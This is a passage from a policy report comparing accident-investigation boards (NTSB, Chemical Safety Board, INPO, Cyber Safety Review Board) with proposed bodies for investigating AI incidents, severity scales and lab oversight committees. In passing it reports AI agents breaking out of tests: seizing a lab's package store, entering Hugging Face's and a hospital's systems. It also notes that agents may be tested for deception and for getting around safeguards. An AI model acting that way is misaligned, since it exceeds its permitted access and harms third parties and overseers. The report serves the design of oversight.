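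The bias could go either way. If the Force had recommended mandatory reporting, a frightening account of the hospital break-in would help its case, and a finding that the hospital had used a weak password would not. Labs would have reason to suspect exaggeration, and some might answer only the questions the law required them to. With less evidence, the body's next judgement would be worse.

Pressure would probably affect how the question is framed more than the account of what the agent did, because a lab that held the logs could contradict a false account. It would be easier to ask how the agent got in but not whether the reporting policy worked, or to treat the event as an ordinary cyber attack. Clayton might not have to request this if he gave the job to the National Intelligence Council, which is part of his office, because its analysts would remember what happened to their leaders in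 2025.

If these inferences are right, an incident assessment is most likely to change federal policy if it arrives before the Force makes its recommendations, which are expected in February 2027. After the president has publicly adopted them, officials will be more likely to cite assessments that support the policy and to ignore or dispute the rest.

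## Do investigation boards get their recommendations adopted?

An accident investigation board addresses each recommendation to a named organisation, and the best-known American board publishes the replies. This makes uptake much easier to measure than for intelligence assessments, which seldom contain specific recommendations for leaders. In November 2026, two members of Congress proposed a similar board for cyber and AI incidents.

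### How the National Transportation Safety Board works

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and significant accidents in other forms of transport. Congress created it in 1967 within the Department of Transportation and made it fully independent in 1975, because a board inside the department could not easily criticise the department's regulators. The president appoints its five members, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three may belong to one party. The board cannot fine a company or ground an aircraft.

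The board can subpoena records and testimony, but its investigators still need help from people who know the aircraft. It therefore admits the manufacturer, the airline, the unions and the regulator, the FAA, as "parties". Parties send specialists, but not lawyers or insurers, to join the groups that establish the facts, and they may propose findings in writing. The board's staff then write the analysis without the parties, and its members vote on the probable cause. If the weekend break-in at the software company were investigated this way, the lab's engineers would help explain the agent's transcript but take no part in deciding what caused the incident.

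The board does not decide who is liable, and federal law bars the use of its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. This protects the board's judgement more than it protects the company. A jury can still hear the facts that investigators collect, so an engineer who admits a mistake is taking a legal risk.

In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight. The board eventually found that four bolts had been missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. But Boeing had no record of who had removed and refitted the panel, and its security cameras had recorded over the relevant footage after 30 days, so a subpoena could not have produced either the record or the footage.

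The board also had some leverage over Boeing, because a manufacturer that is party to an investigation wants to know what investigators have found. When a Boeing executive discussed the investigation with reporters in June 2024, the board cut off the company's access to investigative information.

### What the acceptance figures show

The Secretary of Transportation must answer each recommendation within 90 days, saying whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it, and must publicly give reasons for any refusal. The board tracks progress in a public database until it closes the recommendation. Each year, according to PolicyRisk, the board must send Congress a list of recommendations to the Secretary or the Coast Guard that it closed as unacceptable, with explanations from both sides.

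The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* reports that in 2025 the board issued 131 recommendations, closed 67 as acceptable and closed 9 as unacceptable. Of those 76 closures, 88% were acceptable. Dividing 67 by 131 would not give an adoption rate, because most recommendations take several years to close, and because the board counts a new recommendation once but counts a closed one separately for each recipient.

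Other counts are less flattering:

| Count | Recommendations covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB, 2025 | Closed that year as acceptable or unacceptable | 88% acceptable |
| NTSB, older undated figure | More than 12,100 issued since 1967 | Success rate of almost 82% |
| InvestigateTV and the Arnolt Center | Sent to the FAA over about 25 years | Nearly 25% closed as unacceptable or superseded after another crash |
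| Journalism centre's analysis | 81 sent to the rail regulator | Regulator acted on 5 |

The older figure comes from AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues*, the FAA count from InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air*, and the rail count from *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026). These sources use different methods, so their percentages are not directly comparable. The rail figure still suggests that one recipient can be very reluctant to adopt recommendations even when the average adoption rate is high. This matters for AI because a board would send most of its recommendations to about half a dozen labs, and one uncooperative lab could account for much of the risk.

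"Closed, acceptable" means that the board is satisfied with what the recipient did, not that the danger has gone. After a seaplane crash killed ten people in September 2022, the board asked the manufacturer to tell operators that certain moisture seals were not approved. The manufacturer did so, and the board closed the recommendation in April 2026. The closed status does not show how many operators checked their aircraft and removed the seals.

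The acceptance rate also leaves out recommendations that are still open. Suppose a board makes 100 recommendations to a regulator, which adopts 60 easy ones, refuses 5 and spends fifteen years studying the other 35. The board can report an acceptance rate of 92% (60 of the 65 closed recommendations), although the regulator has adopted only 60 of the 100 and has probably left the most difficult ones until last.

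### ADS-B In and the 2025 collision

The US National Transportation Safety Board has recommended ADS-B In since 2008 but has not persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration to require it, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026). ADS-B In is a receiver that shows pilots the aircraft around them. It picks up signals from ADS-B Out, which aircraft in busy American airspace must carry and which broadcasts their position about once a second. Some airlines fitted ADS-B In anyway, and many private pilots use a portable receiver with an iPad.

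On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position. Army investigators blamed this partly on faulty equipment, but the crew also had permission to fly without broadcasting. An ADS-B In receiver on the jet could still have helped, because ground stations can relay the radar position of an aircraft that is not transmitting. *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, in the NTSB's simulations, a receiver could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision.

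In its preliminary report, the board counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. On 85 of those occasions they were much closer. The FAA already had this information, so better reporting of near misses would not have been enough without someone to analyse the data and the authority to move the helicopters.

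In March 2025, the board issued urgent recommendations to keep helicopters off part of their usual route when airliners were using certain runways. The Secretary of Transportation acted on them at once, since he could do so by order and at little cost. Requiring ADS-B In, by contrast, meant new equipment for thousands of aircraft. It also meant a dispute with the Pentagon, because the board wanted the equipment on military aircraft too.

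The Senate unanimously passed its bill, the ROTOR Act, in December 2025. The board adopted its final report, with 75 findings and 50 recommendations, the following month, so the report cannot have prompted the vote, though the board's earlier advice and its three-day hearing in summer 2025 may well have influenced it.

The Senate bill failed in the House in February 2026. Members voted 264 to 133 in favor, but the procedure required two-thirds, and the bill would have passed if one opponent had changed sides. The Pentagon had withdrawn its support shortly before, and Mike Rogers, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, argued that regular broadcasts would reveal the movements of bombers and fighters to adversaries. His objection is reasonable for ADS-B Out, which broadcasts an aircraft's position, but does not apply to ADS-B In, which only receives signals. The bill covered both and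 would have repealed most of the military's exemption from broadcasting.

In April, the House passed its own ALERT Act, which gave the FAA more discretion and the military more exceptions. Negotiations then stalled. In July, the NTSB complained that the country was "no closer" to fixing many of the safety gaps behind the crash.

In October, the victims' families distributed the report of the Army's own investigation, completed in May. The lead investigator recommended ADS-B In receivers for Army flights over heavily built-up areas. That recommendation made it harder to argue that the military could not accept the receivers. Senators immediately cited the report to support their bill, according to a CQ Roll Call article on AviationPros.

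Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell announced an agreement on 17 November, at a demonstration the families had organised outside the Capitol. It would require civilian aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out to carry ADS-B In as well. Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, notes that the military provisions were still under negotiation, and they remained unfinished in early December, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*. The bill is not yet law, and if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January, the next Congress will have to start again.

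The crash and the families' campaign probably explain why Congress took up ADS-B In when it did, since the board had recommended it for 17 years without getting a law. But the board greatly influenced what the bills contained. Its recommendation gave legislators a specific proposal with a technical case behind it. The board also objected to the original House bill for leaving out the ADS-B In requirement, and negotiators have since been trying to address all 50 of its recommendations, as The Straits Times' *US Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* describes.

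An AI board could prepare recommendations in the same way, but it should expect less public pressure. Nobody died in the break-in at Hugging Face, and an obscure software company is unlikely to draw crowds of supporters to the Capitol. Recommendations that require little work might be adopted quickly, while those that require a lab to delay a model might not be adopted until an agent causes much worse harm.

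### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board was an attempt to bring the NTSB model to cyber security. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set it up the following year. Its first 15 members served part-time and came from government agencies and private companies. A DHS official chaired it, with Heather Adkins of Google as deputy chair. It had no subpoena power, so it relied on companies to cooperate.

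It published three reports:

| Report | Subject | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | A flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software | Advice to many organisations, with no single recipient responsible |
| August 2023 | Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included teenagers | New federal rules against hijacking phone numbers in November 2023, which regulators had proposed in 2021 |
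| April 2024 | The theft of US officials' emails from Microsoft's cloud service | Changes at Microsoft that the company linked to the report |

The Microsoft report is the best evidence that the board has influence. Hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the emails of senior officials, including the Commerce Secretary. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul.

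One fairly clear effect of the board's work was that Microsoft corrected a public statement. In September 2023, Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers probably obtained the key. By November, it had told the board that the explanation was inaccurate, but it did not correct the public version until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. Microsoft might have corrected the statement eventually anyway, but the timing and the board's questions are strong evidence that the board caused it to act when it did.

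The broader reforms are harder to attribute to the report. In May 2024, a month after it came out, Microsoft expanded its security programme to include the board's recommendations and tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every problem the board had identified and was acting on all 16 of the recommendations that applied to it, out of 25. However, Microsoft had started the programme in November 2023 and had suffered a separate Russian intrusion before expanding it. The report probably made the reforms larger and faster, but Microsoft would have made some anyway.

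The Cyber Safety Review Board could not make Microsoft adopt its recommendations. But the US government is one of Microsoft's largest customers, and Congress summoned the company's president, Brad Smith, to answer for the findings, so Microsoft had commercial and political reasons to respond. AI labs that sell to the government have similar reasons, but a small developer with no federal contracts would have fewer.

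Critics argued that people employed by technology companies should not judge those companies or their competitors. Adkins stepped aside for the Microsoft review because her employer, Google, competes with Microsoft for government business. When a member steps aside, the board avoids the most obvious conflict but loses that member's expertise. The problem would be worse in AI, because most people who understand advanced agents work for the lab under review, one of its rivals or a contractor that wants business from both.

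Critics also objected to the board's choice of cases. Biden's order had told it to start with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies entered federal agencies' networks through a software update. DHS had it examine Log4j instead, and it never published a review of SolarWinds. Senators discussed the board's performance at a January 2024 hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, recorded in *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024).

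DHS had already recognised that the board was legally fragile. Its *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have established the board in law, but Congress did not pass it. On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, the department issued a memorandum dismissing the members of all its advisory committees, including this board. This ended the board and its investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American telephone companies. The board never published its findings.

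### The Chemical Safety Board

A law gives a board more protection but does not guarantee it influence. The US Chemical Safety Board investigates explosions, fires and toxic releases at industrial sites. Congress created it in 1990, but it did not begin work until 1998. Like the NTSB, it has members appointed by the president, can issue subpoenas and cannot punish anyone.

In 2006, the US Chemical Safety Board recommended that the federal workplace safety regulator, OSHA, write a general standard for combustible dust. The board had identified 281 dust fires and explosions over 25 years, which killed 119 people. In February 2008, sugar dust exploded at a refinery in Georgia and killed 14 more. OSHA began work on a standard in 2009 but dropped it from its agenda in 2017 without issuing one.

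Subpoenas do not always get information quickly. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, resisted the board's demands for information about the 2010 explosion. A federal appeals court ruled for the board in 2014, and the board published its final report in 2016, six years after the explosion, which is longer than most AI models stay in use.

The board has sometimes had more success with states. California rewrote its refinery safety rules in 2017 after the board investigated a fire at a Chevron refinery, although the state had also conducted its own review. An AI board that made no progress with federal regulators could take its recommendations to California or New York, which already regulate advanced models.

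Funding is another weakness. The board's budget is roughly $14 million a year. Trump proposed closing the board in every budget of his first term, but Congress kept funding it. In 2025, his administration again proposed closing it, this time by the end of September 2026. Even when such proposals fail, they make it harder to recruit investigators, and a company that expects the board to close has less reason to settle a dispute with it.

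### The ROOT CAUSE Act

Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November 2026. The bill would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. The board would determine the causes of major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, and recommend ways to prevent similar ones.

The table compares the main provisions with the record of the earlier boards. It draws on Infosecurity Magazine and ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

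| Provision | Weakness it addresses | Weakness it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A board established by law | DHS closed the Cyber Safety Review Board with a memorandum | Congress or the White House could still starve the board of money, as the Chemical Safety Board's history shows |
| A home inside CISA | A new board would not have to build everything from nothing | The board might have to criticise its parent agency, a conflict the NTSB escaped in 1975 |
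| Rules on membership and conflicts of interest | Critics doubted that company employees could judge competitors | Few independent people understand advanced agents |
| Published criteria and a majority vote to open a case | DHS replaced the SolarWinds review with another case | A majority could still refuse an awkward case, whereas the NTSB must investigate every civil aviation accident |
| Rules on access to information | The Cyber Safety Review Board relied on cooperation | The rules cannot recover deleted records, and they may not include a power to compel |
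| Protection of sensitive material | Labs fear revealing secrets to competitors | Heavy redaction could stop outsiders from checking the findings |
| No regulatory or enforcement power | Companies are more candid with a body that cannot punish them | The board would depend on others to act, as the Chemical Safety Board does |
| Regular congressional oversight | Recommendations can disappear without anyone asking about them | Oversight of the board does not oblige a lab or agency to answer it |

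The provision on access to information matters most for the quality of the board's judgements. Infosecurity Magazine describes rules on access but does not mention subpoenas. If the board cannot compel evidence, it will have roughly the same powers as the body that investigated Microsoft. That body worked well with Microsoft, which chose to cooperate.

The two accounts also differ on liability. Infosecurity Magazine says the board's reviews would not assign liability, while ExecutiveGov says nobody would face liability based on its findings. If Infosecurity Magazine is right, the hacked software company could probably quote the report in a lawsuit against the lab. If ExecutiveGov is right, the report would be protected more like an NTSB report, and the lab's engineers would have less reason to argue over its wording.

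Because the bill focuses on cyber incidents, the board might have no authority over control incidents without a break-in, such as the visa applications. It could probably investigate the weekend break-in if it considered the damage serious enough.

Staffing could limit the board even if the bill passes unchanged. CISA had about 1,000 fewer employees in May 2026 than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Bacon, Walkinshaw Push Congress to Strengthen CISA Amid Rising AI Cyber Threats*. The investigators who reviewed OpenAI's agents needed weeks to understand a few days of activity, so a board that borrowed a handful of busy CISA analysts could review very few cases a year.

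A bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in September is closer to the NTSB model. It would create an independent five-member board with subpoena power, public reports and an anonymous channel for near misses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that the president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them. These provisions address the weaknesses in independence and access that the ROOT CAUSE Act may leave, but the board would still need annual funding and could not force anyone to adopt its recommendations.

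Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January. Luttrell did not seek re-election, so another member would have to reintroduce his bill. In MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*, a Democratic committee aide said the incoming Democratic majority in the House wants to respond to recent computer outages and may try to reverse cuts to federal agencies.

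## Who should run the body, and what powers does it need?

Each of the two bills in Congress would create a public board to investigate AI incidents. An independent board created by law is one of four main models. The others are a unit close to the head of government, an industry-run body under public supervision, and outside non-profits that investigate by agreement.

### A unit close to the head of government

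Supporters of the Super Intelligence Force can fairly claim that officials near the president have several advantages. In an emergency, such as an AI agent still moving through a hospital's servers, they can get the NSA, CISA and the lab's chief executive on one call within the hour. They can see secret intelligence on whether a foreign service is involved, and the president is likely to listen to people he chose.

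The same closeness makes politicisation more likely and gives the unit little security, because it can lose influence even if nobody abolishes it. Chris Fall resigned in July 2026 after about three months as head of the federal testing centre now called CAISSI. He gave no reason, but Kahn (2026) writes in *A FINRA for AI?* that people believed the centre had lost influence in a struggle within the administration over AI policy. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic.

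Outsiders may also learn little from it. The White House lets labs submit new models for government review up to 30 days before release but has not published which models qualify or how the review works, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. A joint body that worked this way might advise the president well without the hospital ever learning what had happened to it.

### An independent board created by law

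A law can give a board subpoena power, members with fixed terms and a list of cases it must take, as the best accident boards have. It can also keep the board separate from whoever approved the technology. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a federal agency like the FAA that could block a model's release from the agency's first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). If that agency approved a model that later broke into a hospital's computer systems, it would be poorly placed to investigate, because its own approval might be part of the cause. For this reason, the FAA certifies aircraft in the United States and the NTSB investigates accidents.

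Opponents can reasonably doubt that Congress will design such a board well or soon. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that the companies had reached no consensus on standards and that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people building the models. His point about expertise applies more to a law that sets technical standards than to one that creates investigators, because legislators can require a lab to keep logs without understanding how an agent is trained. Delay is the more serious problem. Congress has still not passed a law requiring ADS-B In, 18 years after the NTSB first recommended it.

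### An industry-run body

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers and is funded by their firms. Most brokerage firms that deal with the public have to join. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the industry, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties.

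In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a body to which labs would voluntarily submit their most capable models up to 30 days before release. It would test the models for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers could deploy a model in the United States only if it passed them. The body's board would include independent experts and open-source representatives. If the danger was serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among labs.

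Hassabis argues that the work needs excellent researchers and a lot of computing power, and that most of the money should come from industry. An industry body could also start quickly. He wanted it running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called the proposal thoughtful, and David Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation of advanced AI.

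Kahn describes a government version under the SEC, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped to develop. The SEC is an odd supervisor for AI, but it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulator. CAISSI would probably need new legislation to do the same.

Hassabis's essay also prompted talks among Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the idea in a phone call.

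Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the labs would set up their own body without it and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it would set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, but that the labs have not set out any enforcement powers. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo adds that they were still discussing whether the body would test models itself. As of early December, there was no confirmed launch.

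Without federal oversight, the plan lacks what makes firms obey FINRA. A broker that defies FINRA can lose its right to do business, whereas a lab could leave the Standards Authority and keep selling its models. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, accepts the practical case for starting with voluntary rules but wants independent audits and a precise plan for making the rules mandatory.

FINRA has a mixed record. In the first year that it could label risky brokerages "restricted", it labelled none, according to the consulting firm SLCG, which thought at least 13 qualified. SLCG isn't neutral, because it advises firms involved in securities lawsuits. But Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has also said that the regulator's fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply.

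In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry funding to companies paying the credit-rating agencies that rated their debt before the 2008 financial crisis. Nguyen and Tabassi are former senior AI officials at the NSA and NIST. FINRA's public board members must outnumber its industry members, but critics worry that public members can also develop conflicts of interest. The article instead proposes that neutral funders pay for writing the standards, labs pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions carry out the evaluations. An incident body could similarly let labs pay for the computers that rerun an agent, but not let them choose the investigators.

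CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Hassabis would partly address this complaint by exempting less capable models, but the body he proposes would also decide which models count as capable.

For incidents, the largest gap in Hassabis's plan is its timing. The body would examine models shortly before release, but the Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test. Nguyen and colleagues propose an arrangement that would suit an incident body much better. Each lab would sign a multi-year agreement that ties its funding to access, including to internal models, so that it could not quietly withdraw the funding or the access.

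### Outside evaluators working by agreement

METR and Redwood Research showed how useful outside non-profits can be. They already had the skills to read agents' transcripts, they needed no new law, and they published four weeks after OpenAI agreed to the review. In September, Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, which could avoid the delay of negotiating access after an incident.

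However, the lab decides whether an investigation happens. OpenAI chose the dates and could refuse topics, and a lab with more to hide could decline altogether. Nguyen and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as access at the company's discretion, under a confidentiality agreement, for one release at a time. An evaluator that depends on being invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. If it holds unreleased models from every lab, it will also attract spies, and a small non-profit would struggle to defend itself against a foreign intelligence service.

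Governments can make such agreements somewhat firmer. Under the Paris call for AI safety and security, ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised six governments to allow some independent testing and give early warnings. But Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments have not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, and it is unclear how anyone will enforce the promises.

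### What nuclear operators achieved by judging each other

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. They control it and pay for it, so it is probably the closest precedent for the labs' Standards Authority. About every two years, INPO staff and engineers from other companies visit each plant, watch its operators work and rate it from 1 (best) to 5. INPO shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives but not the public. A bad rating embarrasses a company in front of its peers and also costs it money, because the industry's mutual insurer uses the ratings in setting premiums.

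INPO also studies incidents at individual plants and sends the lessons to the others. When its reviewers next visit each plant, they check whether it has applied those lessons. AI labs could copy this fairly easily. If one lab found that a contractor had left its test network open, reviewers could look for the same fault at every other lab.

Peer pressure has limits, as INPO found at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised the plant's managers for years with little effect. In March 1987, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. Early the next year, INPO's president sent the owner a scathing letter. The company's president then resigned and its chairman retired early. Joseph Rees, who tells this story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), concludes that INPO's influence depended partly on having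 a powerful regulator in the background.

American reactors became much more reliable in INPO's first decades. They produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. INPO probably contributed, but the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, owners closed some of the worst plants, and operators gained experience. Inspectors can miss serious damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, although INPO and the regulator had both been visiting the plant for years.

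Two conditions that helped INPO are weaker in AI. Electricity companies were mostly local monopolies in 1979, so they lost nothing by teaching each other, while labs compete for the same customers. Every nuclear company also believed that another meltdown anywhere could end its business. A lab may believe the same about a catastrophe, but after a small break-in at a rival, it might expect to win that rival's customers. Labs also have no equivalent of the operating licence that the nuclear regulator could take away.

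After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, a presidential commission recommended that the oil industry create an institute like INPO and keep it separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group. The industry instead set up its Center for Offshore Safety under the American Petroleum Institute. The labs could avoid this mistake by keeping incident reviews away from their lobbyists.

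### What airlines achieved by sharing data with the regulator

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team began in the late 1990s, after a White House commission set a goal of cutting the rate of fatal airline accidents by 80% in ten years. The FAA and industry jointly lead it, and its members include airlines, manufacturers and unions. The team studies past accidents, estimates how much each possible measure would reduce the risk, and agrees which ones to adopt voluntarily. Since 2007, a related programme has pooled flight recordings and staff safety reports from the airlines. It removes identifying details so analysts can spot hazards without exposing a company or pilot.

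The team says the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The fall was real and large, but no passenger died on a scheduled US airline in 1998, so the starting figure must be based on earlier accidents or an estimate, not on that year alone.

The choice of starting point can make safety seem to improve when it hasn't. The government measured its 80% goal against 1994 to 1996, which included two crashes in 1996 that killed 340 people. Suppose the true risk stays constant, at an average of six fatal crashes every three years. About 8% of three-year periods will still have ten or more by chance. If officials start a safety programme after a period with ten, and the next period has six, the programme will seem to have cut crashes by 40% even though it had no effect.

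Better equipment is another explanation. Airlines installed improved systems that warn pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, and crashes of that kind nearly disappeared among American airlines. The team counts these systems among its measures, but some airlines had begun installing them before the team could have influenced that choice, and the FAA made them compulsory in 2000. The team may have sped up their adoption, but it is difficult to credit it with the whole benefit. There is also no comparable group of American airlines that operated without the team.

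Still, the team is good evidence that competitors will share sensitive data with a regulator for years if they get useful warnings and the data does not lead to punishment. It is much weaker evidence that sharing produced the 83%. An AI version would also have less comparable data, because airlines make millions of similar flights a year, while labs keep changing their agents and tests. Someone also has to act on the data, as the 2025 collision near Washington showed.

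### What happened to the investigators in Syria

In August 2015, the UN Security Council created a Joint Investigative Mechanism with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. An existing OPCW mission could establish only whether chemical weapons had been used. In 2016, the new investigators attributed three chlorine attacks to the Syrian government and one mustard gas attack to the Islamic State group.

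The Council renewed the investigators' mandate that November, even though they had named the government. In February 2017, other members proposed sanctions over the findings, but China and Syria's ally Russia vetoed them. On 24 October, Russia vetoed another renewal, two days before the investigators were due to report on a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun. The investigators then blamed the Syrian government for the attack. Russia vetoed two more attempts to extend the mandate in November, and the mechanism closed.

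Russia argued that the investigators had used poor methods and had not visited the site of the sarin attack. They stayed away for security reasons, but the criticism had some merit, because samples that investigators collect themselves are better evidence than samples other people give them. However, Russia could have demanded better methods and let the work continue. Its vetoes protected an ally, whether or not its objections were sincere.

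In June 2018 the OPCW's member states bypassed the veto by voting 82 to 24, more than the required two-thirds majority, to let the organisation assign blame itself. The organisation's new team blamed Syria for further attacks, and in 2021 the members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its right to vote.

A joint AI body is vulnerable in the same way if a lab or government it may have to criticise can end its mandate. Three labs that founded and funded a Standards Authority could close it, or one of them could leave after a harsh report. A fixed term of several years, with money committed in advance, would make retaliation slower and more visible. Altman has suggested an American-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Syrian case is a good reason not to let any single country veto that forum's investigations.

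### Should a finding trigger action by itself?

Decision-makers often ignore assessments, which is an argument for making some responses automatic. For example, if a joint body rated an incident at level 4, every lab would have to pause similar tests. The UK has tried both a scale that leaves the response open and one that came with a policy for each level.

The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre sets the UK's national terrorism threat level, which runs from "low" to "critical". It is based at MI5, the security service, and has staff from many departments and agencies. It sets the level independently of ministers, who then decide what to do. The centre raised the level to critical the day after the Manchester Arena bombing in May 2017. The government then used an existing plan to send soldiers to guard important sites, which freed armed police for other work. The critical level made this decision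 easier but did not require the government to send soldiers.

The centre's independence does not guarantee that its judgements are right. In May 2005 the centre lowered the threat level, about six weeks before suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. A parliamentary committee later found the change reasonable on the evidence available. The centre's overall accuracy is hard to measure, as it is with other warnings.

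In May 2020, the UK introduced a five-level COVID-19 alert scale and a new centre modelled on the terrorism one. The chief medical officers of the UK's four nations agreed the level. The government published its policy for each level. It would keep the existing restrictions at level 4 and relax them gradually at level 3. But on 1 June, while the country was still at level 4, it let groups of six meet outdoors in England and reopened some school classes. The medical officers lowered the level to 3 on 19 June.

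The scale later became even less informative. The level stayed at 4 from late September 2020 until 4 January 2021, while England had early closing for pubs, different rules for different regions, and a four-week national lockdown, so a reader could not have guessed the policy from the level alone. Ministers had reasons for departing from the scale, since they also had to consider jobs, schools and public patience.

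Automatic responses also change the incentives of the people who choose the level. Analysts can use "critical" freely if it only means that an attack is highly likely in the near future, but if it also closed every railway station, they would hesitate to use it and ministers would want to influence the decision. Two British scales are too little evidence to prove this, but it fits what happened to intelligence agencies when leaders needed a particular answer.

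### Severity levels for AI incidents

Large automatic pauses would be hard to keep, even when they are justified. Suppose a second break-in would do a lab 20 times as much harm as pausing a type of test, and the pause would prevent it. The lab should pause whenever the chance of a second break-in is above 5%. If the chance is typically 10% when the rule applies, pausing is justified, but nine in ten pauses will turn out to have been unnecessary. After a few of those, managers will want to abolish the rule or persuade someone to choose a lower level.

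Small automatic steps are easier to justify. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests two days after finding that agents had taken over its package store. Requiring approval from someone outside the testing team before a restart would have been a small burden. It might not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the outsider could have approved the restart, but someone would at least have had to ask how the agents had gained control.

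An AI scale could therefore make the early steps automatic and leave the expensive decisions to people:

| What has happened | Automatic step | Decision for a named person |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breached a limit inside the lab | The lab preserves the logs and the model | Whether to change the test |
| An agent gained administrator control or unauthorised internet access | The lab stops that type of test until someone outside the team approves a restart | Whether to stop other tests |
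| An agent entered another organisation's systems | The lab warns the victim and anyone else using the same test environment | Whether to pause training or delay a release |

These levels depend on facts that a lab can establish within hours. It may take weeks to work out whether the agent meant to deceive anyone, or whether other labs' agents have the same tendency, so the first steps should not wait for those judgements. The joint body can publish them later, with a probability and a confidence level.

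A lab also should not choose the severity level alone. The US agencies' October guidance leaves severity scores to each lab for now. Nuclear power has a common international scale from 0 to 7, but the affected country normally rates its own accidents. Japan first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident 4, then 5, and raised it to 7 only after a month. On the second day, the government was able to order people within 20 kilometres to leave because the evacuation did not depend on the rating.

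### The White House accord's committees

Someone inside each lab has to receive the warning and decide what to do. In the accord that AI company leaders signed with President Trump in September, each company promised to designate a committee of its board to do part of this job, so there will be several committees instead of one national body. The companies aim to have the committees meet by 31 January 2027.

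The committee is the last of four layers. Engineers operate the controls, an internal team checks that they work, and an outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. The committee receives reports from all of them and must ensure that the company fixes any problems, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The controls are supposed to keep models from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways, so the committee's job includes dealing with a model that breaks into a system during a test.

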